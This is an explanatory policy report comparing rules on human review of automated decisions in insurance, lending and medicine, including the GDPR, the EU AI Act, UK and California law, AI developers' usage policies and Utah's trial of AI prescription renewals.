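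The law firm TLT lists three exceptions to the GDPR's restriction on significant decisions made solely by automated means. An organisation may automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person explicitly consents, or if EU or national law allows it. Under the first two exceptions, the person can ask for human intervention and contest the result. An organisation that uses health data also needs either explicit consent or a substantial public interest recognised in law.

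Under guidance from European data protection authorities, a company can't avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions by having an employee confirm each result as a token gesture. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

The EU's highest court, the CJEU, made it even harder to avoid the rules on automated decisions in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a loan applicant known as OQ a poor score, and the lender refused her the loan. SCHUFA argued that the lender had made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had described a low score as leading to refusal "in almost all cases". Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* reads the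 ruling as applying even when bank staff take part, if they nearly always follow the score.

The judges worried about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, OQ would have to ask the lender to explain a score it hadn't calculated. SCHUFA could explain the score but would have no duty under Article 22 to do so. The court also held that the article prohibits these decisions in principle, so people don't have to invoke it, as Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* explains.

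The ruling leaves much unresolved. According to Verfassungsblog, it is less clear that a score is a decision than that the other two conditions were met, and the court relied on the German court's account of how lenders behave. The judges did not set a figure for how often a lender must follow a score before the lender "draws strongly" on it.

### The same reasoning applied to a denial recommendation

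The GDPR doesn't govern an American insurer's decisions about American patients, so this is only an analogy. The insurer's model plays the part of SCHUFA, and the clinician plays the part of the lender. The share of denial recommendations that become denials is

1 − override rate.

If clinicians reject 6% of recommended denials, the other 94% are issued. If they reject 0.2%, 99.8% are issued, which surely counts as "almost all cases". By the court's reasoning, the insurer's software would then have made the decision, even though a physician signed every letter.

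But careful clinicians would also confirm nearly every recommendation from a very accurate model, so agreement alone doesn't show reliance. A fair version of the test would therefore need other evidence of how clinicians reached their decisions, such as how often they caught planted errors.

The analogy with SCHUFA is closest when an outside company supplies the model. UnitedHealth's description of nH Predict as a "care support tool" resembles SCHUFA's argument that the lender makes the decision. If the disputed allegations in *Lokken* were true, the court's reasoning in the SCHUFA case would treat the model's 14-day projection as the decision and make its supplier answerable for it. If medical directors review each patient's condition individually, as UnitedHealth says, the projection would be only one piece of evidence.

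### What the EU AI Act means by oversight

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places its heaviest duties on AI systems that it classifies as high-risk. The text of the European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers, the companies that develop these systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee a system must be able to:

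- understand what it can and can't do, and detect malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop it safely.

Article 26 adds that the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This covers more than most insurance laws do, particularly on authority. The duty about automation bias is probably the weakest of the five, because awareness of the bias may not change behaviour, as the trial of AI-trained physicians in Pakistan suggests.

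Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't require a person to approve each decision. Suppose an AI system issues 1,000 denials a week, 50 of them wrong, and an overseer reads a random sample of 100. The overseer will find about five of the wrong denials and can reverse them. The other 45 stand unless those errors prompt the overseer to stop the system or reopen the week's cases. Whether Article 14 would allow so small a sample depends on the risks. An American human-approval mandate would require someone to read all 1,000 files, and Article 22 of the GDPR might separately prohibit the denials nobody read.

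Approving every decision doesn't amount to oversight either. Dr Lee sees one file at a time. If an update caused the model to start misreading therapy notes, she might correct a few of the errors without realising that they had a common cause. Someone who compared denial rates before and after the update could notice the change and switch the model off. An insurer needs people to review individual decisions and to monitor the model as a whole, and a law that requires one doesn't ensure the other.

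### Two people for a biometric match

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human approval in only one case, remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance, for example by comparing faces in a crowd with a watchlist. Nobody may act on a match, whatever its confidence score, until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it.

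A high score may not be enough. In an invented example, a camera scans 100,000 people who aren't on the watchlist and wrongly matches 0.1% of them, or 100 people. If it also correctly spots one wanted person, only one of its 101 alerts is right. Like the insurance mandates, the rule is one-sided, because no human has to check the software's decision to dismiss someone it doesn't match.

The two-person rule doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law, although a false match in these settings could lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry. The act's explanatory recitals also allow the system's operator to be one of the two people. An operator who has already accepted the match may not be much of an independent check.

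An equivalent rule for health insurance would require two clinicians to confirm each denial separately. This would catch more wrong denials if the clinicians worked independently, but the insurer would pay for up to twice as many reviews.

### Health insurance, public benefits and the new dates

The AI Act lists the uses that make a system high-risk. One entry covers risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance. Another covers systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits and services, including healthcare. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the list is exhaustive.

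Neither entry mentions prior authorisation by a private insurer. Deciding whether to cover an injection isn't pricing, and it probably isn't risk assessment, which to insurers means estimating how much a person is likely to cost. A private insurer's model could therefore be high-risk when it sets the sciatica patient's premium but not when it recommends refusing the injection. If a public health service used the model to refuse the injection, the entry on benefits would be much more likely to apply. Even the entry on pricing is unsettled. *EC Guidelines on Classifying High-Risk AI Systems* (Hadjistyllis, 2026), a summary for Europe's actuarial association, says the guidelines will determine whether life and health insurance pricing models fall within the act.

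Under the European Commission's draft, a company can't avoid the high-risk category by adding a person to the process. Human involvement matters only as evidence that the software's task is narrow, preparatory or an improvement to work a person has already completed. The draft also treats several components as a single system if together they materially influence a decision. In the earlier pipeline, the components that extract notes, compare them with the policy and draft a recommendation would count as one system, even if each seemed harmless alone. This is better than asking only which component issued the denial, because the mistake about the therapist's note could have begun at any step.

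These duties don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from August 2, 2026 because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. They now start on December 2, 2027 for the listed uses, including insurance pricing and public benefits, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A system on the market before the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. An insurer could therefore have a reason to launch a pricing model before the deadline and avoid significant design changes afterward.

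The European Commission also proposed amending the GDPR in the same package of reforms, and those amendments were still under negotiation in August 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

### The UK moves the person to a later stage

The United Kingdom kept Article 22 after leaving the EU, then replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Since February 2026, organisations have had much more freedom to automate significant decisions. They must tell the person affected about the decision and let them respond to it and contest it. For most decisions, they have to provide human intervention only after the decision is made, and only if the person requests it.

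In the inspector general's audit of Medicare Advantage, appeals corrected only a fifth of wrongful denials. If requests for human review corrected the same share of a British lender's wrongful refusals, about 40 of every 50 would stand. The number could be lower, because asking for human review may be easier than appealing a medical denial.

The act keeps a stricter rule for sensitive data, including health data. An organisation can't fully automate a significant decision that uses such data unless the person has explicitly consented, or unless the decision serves a substantial public interest and is either necessary for a contract or authorised by law. A British medical insurer that wanted software alone to refuse to cover an injection would have to meet one of these tests. It might meet the second, because UK law already recognises that some insurance work can serve a substantial public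 interest.

The act also defines a solely automated decision as one with no "meaningful human involvement". Anyone judging whether involvement was meaningful must consider how far the decision relied on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. Like the SCHUFA ruling, this test concerns the model's influence, but it doesn't specify what the human reviewer must read or do.

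### California defines human involvement

California's privacy agency answered that question more directly in regulations it completed in 2025. A business that uses technology for significant decisions has human involvement only if the reviewer meets three conditions:

1. The reviewer knows how to interpret the technology's output and use it to make the decision.
2. The reviewer analyses the output together with any other information relevant to the decision.
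3. The reviewer has the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

Dr Lee might meet the first condition, and she formally meets the third. She fails the second because she didn't open the therapist's note, which was relevant. Her signature therefore wouldn't count as human involvement under this definition. The definition sets no minimum time, but it indirectly limits a reviewer's speed, because nobody could analyse a 60-page file in 48 seconds.

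Failing the test doesn't make the decision unlawful, but it means the business has to notify people before it uses the technology, explain its use on request, and usually let them opt out. The business doesn't have to offer the opt-out if it provides an appeal to a human who can overturn the decision. These duties begin on January 1, 2027 for businesses that already use the technology.

The regulations will rarely apply to prior authorisation, because California's privacy law exempts patient information that federal health privacy rules already protect. They are still useful as a model for insurance. SB 1120 specifies who may deny care and what that person must consider, and a legislature could add the three conditions to define how that person takes part in the decision.

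### Lending: reasons without a reviewer

American lenders can let a model refuse a loan without human approval, even when its confidence is low. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its main regulation instead require lenders to explain refusals. A lender must generally notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses, it must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. A reason such as "income insufficient for amount of credit requested" might be specific enough, but telling applicants only that they failed to reach a qualifying score is not.

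This approach avoids the problem of people signing without reading. It also lets the applicant check, for example, whether the lender recorded the right income. An insurer that followed it could deny the injection automatically, provided the letter said the file showed two weeks of therapy and no reason for stopping. The patient's doctor could then send the missing note.

Copying the model has two difficulties. Unlike a rejected borrower, who can apply to another lender the next day, the sciatica patient usually can't change insurers mid-treatment. A specific reason also helps only if somebody acts on it, and the low rate of appeals suggests that giving reasons alone would leave many wrongful denials in place.

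### What AI developers require of their customers

An insurer that builds its software on a commercial language model must also follow the developer's terms. The current version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* for Claude, effective November 12, 2026, requires a qualified person to "meaningfully review" certain high-risk recommendations before anyone uses them to implement a decision. These include recommendations about medical diagnosis, insurance claims, prior authorisation and medical necessity. The reviewer must have relevant training or experience, a licence where the law requires one, and the authority to change the recommendation. The insurer must also tell the patient that AI was involved.

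Anthropic's insurance rules require human review only for decisions that aren't favourable. Where the law permits, Claude may approve prior authorisation for care that a clinician has ordered, or approve payment of a claim, without human review. Anthropic doesn't treat a partial or conditional approval as favourable, so a person would have to review a proposal to authorise one injection when the doctor had requested two. Several state laws leave open whether such approvals need human review.

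The policy's exclusions are wider than they first appear. It doesn't cover internal summaries that aren't the final recommendation, or fixed rules that the model applies without judgement. An insurer could have Claude summarise the file, leaving out page 11, and have a separate program count the weeks of therapy and deny the request. Neither step clearly triggers the review requirement, although the denial would still break many state laws. The European Commission's draft guidelines handle this better because they assess connected components together.

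OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in effect since November 20, cover the subject much more briefly. They prohibit customers from automating "high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review", including in insurance and medicine. Separate guidance from OpenAI applies a similar rule to ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks for users. The policies make no exception for favourable decisions, so on a literal reading a person should review automatic approvals too. But OpenAI doesn't define the review or say who is qualified to do it, and it can exempt individual customers. Dr Lee's 48 seconds might satisfy this policy but would be harder to defend as the meaningful review that Anthropic requires.

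Both policies could reach people whom state laws leave out. For example, if a company that runs a self-funded employer plan used one of these models to recommend a first denial, the AI supplier's policy would require a human review. Anthropic's coverage may be recent. An earlier Anthropic update said its high-risk requirements applied to consumer-facing outputs and not to dealings between businesses, whereas the current policy covers anyone who uses the products to make a listed recommendation. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes most of the year's changes as clarifications.

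However, these contracts are a weak substitute for law. The developer can suspend a customer, but it usually can't see whether a clinician opened the patient's notes, and it loses revenue if it cuts off a large insurer. Neither policy gives patients a way to appeal a denial. An insurer that dislikes the terms can instead run an openly available model on its own computers.

### The rules compared

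| Rule | Which decisions need a person? | At what stage? | What must the person be able to do? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US health insurance mandates | Denials on medical grounds | Before the denial takes effect | Hold suitable qualifications; some states also require independent judgement | Many in force |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Decisions with serious effects, unless an exception applies | Before the decision; on request afterwards under some exceptions | Change the decision after considering the relevant data, according to regulators' guidance | In force |
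| EU AI Act, general oversight | No individual decision; high-risk systems need overseers | While the system is in use | Understand, interpret, override and stop the system | Applies from December 2027 for listed uses |
| EU AI Act, biometric check | Action on a remote biometric match, with exceptions | Before anyone acts | Verify the match separately from a second person | Applies from December 2027 |
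| UK Data (Use and Access) Act | Significant decisions that use sensitive data, unless an exception applies | Before those decisions; on request after others | Be involved in a "meaningful" way | In force |
| California privacy regulations | None, but a business without human involvement has extra duties | Before the decision, to avoid those duties | Interpret the output, analyse the relevant information and change the result | Duties begin January 2027 |
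| US lending law | None | No human stage; the lender must give specific reasons for a refusal | Not applicable | In force |
| Anthropic's policy | Listed high-risk recommendations, except some wholly favourable ones | Before anyone uses the recommendation | Review it meaningfully, with relevant expertise and authority to change it | In effect |
| OpenAI's policies | High-stakes actions in areas such as insurance and medicine | Not specified | Not defined | In effect |

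## Could the requirement be lifted once a system has proved itself?

None of the rules compared above relaxes as an AI system builds a good record. But in a few areas of medicine, regulators already let software act without a clinician approving each decision, or plan to once the software has passed a trial. Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals is the most useful example, because it is designed to remove the physician in stages.

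### Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals

Normally, only licensed professionals may prescribe drugs. In October 2025 Utah agreed not to enforce this rule for 12 months against Doctronic, a company whose chatbot renews prescriptions, and the service opened in January 2026. The *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) allows one extension of up to a year and covers about 190 drugs, including blood pressure tablets, statins, antidepressants, contraceptives and blood thinners. The software may not renew controlled substances, start a new drug or change a treatment.

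The patient proves their identity, photographs the medicine's label and answers questions about side effects, other drugs and recent illness. The software also checks a national prescription database. If it finds no problem, it renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It must pass the case to a physician if the information conflicts, the case is complex or the patient may be having complications from the drug. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician.

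The agreement reduces physician review in three phases:

1. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews every decision before the pharmacy receives the prescription.
2. For the next 1,000 patients, a physician reviews every decision afterwards.
3. From then on, physicians review 5–10% of renewals each month.

The agreement lists what the company must measure, such as how often physicians agree with the software, but it doesn't set the score required to move to the next phase. Fortune (2026) describes the first phase differently, as 250 renewals for each category of medication. The difference matters because 250 patients spread over 190 drugs is an average of fewer than two per drug.

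Seven months after the launch, the trial was still in its first phase, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. In the first five months, the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as laboratory results, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. A second physician then looked at these cases. If approval by either physician counts as agreement, the rate rises to 97%.

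The 97% figure is too high. The second physician saw only cases in which the first had disagreed with the software, so the second review could raise the rate but not lower it. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic, although the state has since begun an independent evaluation. More encouragingly, the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a slide presentation to the state's medical board, reports that reviewers agree with the software as often as they agree with each other.

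The software sent the other 28% of cases to physicians, who thought 31% of these referrals were overcautious. After about three months, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The state also didn't yet have robust evidence of benefits.

Liability is less clear. The agreement preserves an injured patient's right to sue, but the state promises not to discipline a physician who relies on the software if the physician is only the named prescriber and never deals with the patient. Doctronic's terms of service said the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) proposed deleting the malpractice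 clause and lifting the cap for renewals, and the state's slides list updated liability terms among the changes to the trial. Doctronic says it has malpractice insurance for its AI. Michelle Mello said in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts haven't yet decided whether the company would bear a prescribing doctor's usual responsibility.

### Doctors' objections and the replies

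The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the trial only after it had started, and in April asked the state to suspend the trial immediately. The board argued that every refill requires a clinician to reassess the patient. The Utah Department of Commerce refused in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), because a physician was still reviewing every renewal. This is a fair defence of the first phase, but it doesn't answer the board's objection to the third phase, when no physician would review most renewals.

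The board's chair, Alan Smith, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (*Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, 2026) that patients' conditions often change within six months. A blood thinner, for example, becomes dangerous if the patient develops a stomach ulcer. After such criticism, the state proposed in its memo to remove flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, from the list. It also proposed questions about bleeding before any renewal of three drugs that prevent clots, and regular physician visits for patients who take them. Clinical experts had checked the list before the launch, so outside critics seem to have found risks that the experts missed or underestimated.

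Critics also wanted the software to have each patient's full medical record. The state replied that pharmacists and covering doctors often renew prescriptions without one, and that research links missed medication to about 125,000 American deaths a year. A strict requirement could also exclude many of the 22% of adults in Utah who have no primary care provider. But the state conceded in its memo that a full record is most useful for chronic disease, which Doctronic's patients have. It recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records but not require it.

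The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internal medicine doctors, objects that the software's agreement with physicians doesn't by itself show that it is safe. It wants independent evidence before the state ends advance review. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) raises the concern that doctors use expiring prescriptions to bring patients in for check-ups, so even a correct renewal could mean a missed opportunity for care. Adam Meier of the Cicero Institute, a think tank that favours AI, told the Inquirer that resistance comes mainly from health workers' economic fears. Doctors do have an interest in keeping this work, but that doesn't make their request for independent evidence less reasonable.

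Utah is already expanding its programme. In October it approved three more trials that could eventually operate without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*). In one, Nolla Health will use AI to issue first prescriptions for acne, with three stages of physician review (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). The state announced outside evaluators at the same time (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*), which suggests it took some of the criticism seriously.

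### Eye screening and normal chest X-rays

Software that screens for diabetic eye disease had to pass a clinical trial before clinics could use it. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, which examines photographs of the retina and decides whether to refer the patient to an eye specialist. No doctor has to interpret the images. In the main trial, which Abràmoff and colleagues published that year, the software detected 87% of patients with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 91% of the others.

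One autonomous AI system that screens people with diabetes for eye disease missed about one in eight patients who needed a referral. Using it can still be an improvement, because many people with diabetes don't have regular eye examinations. Since 2019, the American Medical Association's policy has been that developers of autonomous AI must accept liability for its failures.

In 2022, the Lithuanian company Oxipit received a CE mark for ChestLink, which allows European hospitals to use the software to report normal chest X-rays without a radiologist. A person reads any X-ray that ChestLink can't classify as normal with high confidence. Plesner and colleagues (2023) tested it on past X-rays from 1,529 patients at Danish hospitals. It flagged 99.1% of the 1,100 abnormal X-rays, while the radiologists' original reports identified 72%. It also cleared 120 of the 429 normal X-rays.

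The software missed ten of the 1,100 abnormal X-rays, but it cleared only 130 X-rays in total, so about one in 13 of its "normal" reports would have been wrong. Only one of the ten missed X-rays had a critical finding. In 2020 the American College of Radiology and the Radiological Society of North America told the FDA that the agency was unlikely to be able to ensure the safety of autonomous AI in radiology without more rigorous testing and monitoring. The Danish figures partly address this concern, since the radiologists missed many more abnormal X-rays than the software did.

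None of these systems refuses treatment that a doctor has requested. Utah's software acts alone only when it gives patients what they asked for, so it is more like automated approval than denial. A "normal" result is closer to a denial, because it can end the search for a disease the patient has. But an insurer saves money when it refuses care, which gives it a reason to accept wrongful denials.

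### How much does a clean record prove?

Suppose software makes *n* independent decisions and reviewers find no errors. If its true error rate is *p*, the probability of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

If software decides 250 cases without an error, the upper bound on its error rate is 1.2% at 95% confidence. Software that was wrong once in every 100 decisions would still have an 8% chance of deciding all 250 correctly. Showing at the same confidence level that the error rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases without an error.

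Utah's first phase would provide even less evidence than this about the decisions that matter, which are the renewals. If the software recommends renewal for 72% of 250 patients, only 180 cases test those decisions, and the bound rises to 1.7%. Patients who renew several drugs add cases, but these aren't fully independent, because one gap in a patient's history could affect all of that patient's renewals. The record isn't clean either, since, on the information collected, neither physician approved about 3% of the recommended renewals.

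For prior authorisation, the earlier cost rule sets the target error rate at *c*/*L*, where *c* is the cost of a review and *L* is the harm from a wrong denial. An insurer would therefore need about 3*L*/*c* denials with no errors. If a review costs $50 and a wrong denial does $10,000 of harm, that is 600 denials. This seems achievable, but the calculation relies on three assumptions that often fail.

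Lifting the requirement once a system has proved itself assumes that the software stays the same. Six hundred error-free decisions by one version are a poor guide to the next version's accuracy if the developer has changed how it weighs evidence. Doctronic's co-founder told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, which would change the error rate that the trial is measuring. Mello warns of "scope creep", in which a vendor makes significant changes after approval with less scrutiny than the first version received. An insurer could repeat the test after each major update, but if updates are frequent, it might never finish testing.

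Later patients also have to resemble those in the test. Utah's memo acknowledges that people who choose an AI service may differ from other patients in unknown ways. An overall error rate can hide a much higher rate in a subgroup. If only ten of the 250 patients take blood thinners, finding no errors in those ten cases is compatible with an error rate as high as 26% among patients who take them. The mix of patients matters as well. In the Danish X-ray study, one in 13 of the software's "normal" reports was wrong. If only 10% of the X-rays had been abnormal, and the software had been as accurate as before on both normal and abnormal ones, the figure would have been about one in 280.

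Finally, the reviewers must be able to recognise an error. If they catch only a share *k* of errors, the bound becomes 3/(*nk*). For 250 cases in which reviewers found no errors, that is 2.4% if they catch half the errors and 6% if they catch a fifth. Automation bias, which the American College of Physicians raises as a concern in Utah, would make the software look safer than it is. Researchers could estimate *k* by planting errors. They also need to follow the patients, because some mistakes only become visible later, for example when a patient bleeds two months after a renewal.

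### Alternatives to approving every denial

A legislature could replace case-by-case approval with a different safeguard. The table compares five options against the four purposes of a human-approval mandate.

| Alternative | Reliability | Responsibility | Fair treatment | Restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampled review | Measures errors but corrects few | No clinician answers for most denials | Most patients get no individual consideration | Weak |
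| Clinician approval only above a level of harm | Keeps a check on the most harmful errors | Kept for serious denials | Kept for serious denials | Lost for minor services |
| Automatic approval with later audit | Finds wrongful approvals | Clinicians still answer for denials | Kept | Kept |
| Penalties for overturned denials | Rewards accuracy in contested cases | The company pays | Nothing before an appeal | Strong if penalties are large |
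| Faster independent appeal | Corrects contested errors | An outside reviewer answers for the final decision | Strong for those who appeal | Depends on how many appeal |

Utah's third phase uses sampled review. With a large enough sample, this is good at detecting a general decline in accuracy, but it makes denials much cheaper. If an insurer reviews 10% of denials at $50 each, the average review cost per denial falls from $50 to $5. Small denials that weren't worth making under the mandate would become profitable.

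Requiring approval only above a set level of harm would reserve clinicians for decisions such as refusing surgery or ending a nursing-home stay. Utah's drug list draws such a line, and the removal of flecainide shows that experts can misplace it. The line should depend on harm rather than price, because a cheap test can detect a serious disease. This option would also remove the cost of review where that cost does most to deter denials, as Cigna's plan to add a nerve test to PxDx illustrates.

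Automatic approval with later audit still requires a human to approve denials. Mandates that cover only denials already let software approve requests, and this option adds a check on those approvals, so it is the easiest to defend. An insurer that finds a wrongful approval should correct the software without billing the patient.

Penalties would have to be large because most wrongful denials go unchallenged. Let *q* be the chance that an appeal overturns a wrongful denial and *s* the amount the denial saves. To make such denials unprofitable, the penalty must exceed

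*s*(1 − *q*)/*q*.

In the inspector general's audit, about a fifth of wrongful denials were reversed. At that rate, if a wrongful denial saves the insurer $1,000, the penalty for a reversed denial must be more than $4,000, in addition to payment for the care, to make such denials unprofitable on average. Someone outside the insurer must decide the appeals, or the insurer could avoid the penalty by upholding its own denials.

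Few patients appeal, so faster independent appeals would help most if they were automatic. Every software denial could go to an outside physician, who would have to decide within two days. This would cost about as much as a human-approval mandate and leave the denial in force for those two days, but the reviewer would no longer work for the company that saves money from the denial.

### What accuracy can't settle

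Better evidence of accuracy directly addresses only the reliability argument. Greater accuracy reduces the number of patients with a complaint, but somebody still has to answer for the remaining errors. Software that is right 99.9% of the time would still make 100 mistakes in 100,000 denials. In Utah, the 91% agreement rate does not affect whether an injured patient can recover more than $200. Legislators could settle that, before or after the software proves itself, by making the developer or insurer liable and requiring it to carry insurance.

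Fair treatment also requires telling the sciatica patient why the insurer refused the injection and giving them a chance to explain why they stopped therapy, even if the system has a record of 3,000 correct denials. Software might be able to do both, but a legislature would have to test that separately from accuracy. Anyone who thinks only a person should refuse care would want to keep the requirement however accurate the software was.

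Restraining insurers is the hardest purpose of human approval to replace, because accurate software could weaken that restraint. Software counts as accurate if its denials follow the insurer's criteria. If reviewing a request costs almost nothing, the insurer can require authorisation for many more services, or adopt stricter criteria where the law allows. Patients would then face more denials and paperwork even if the software applied the criteria without error.
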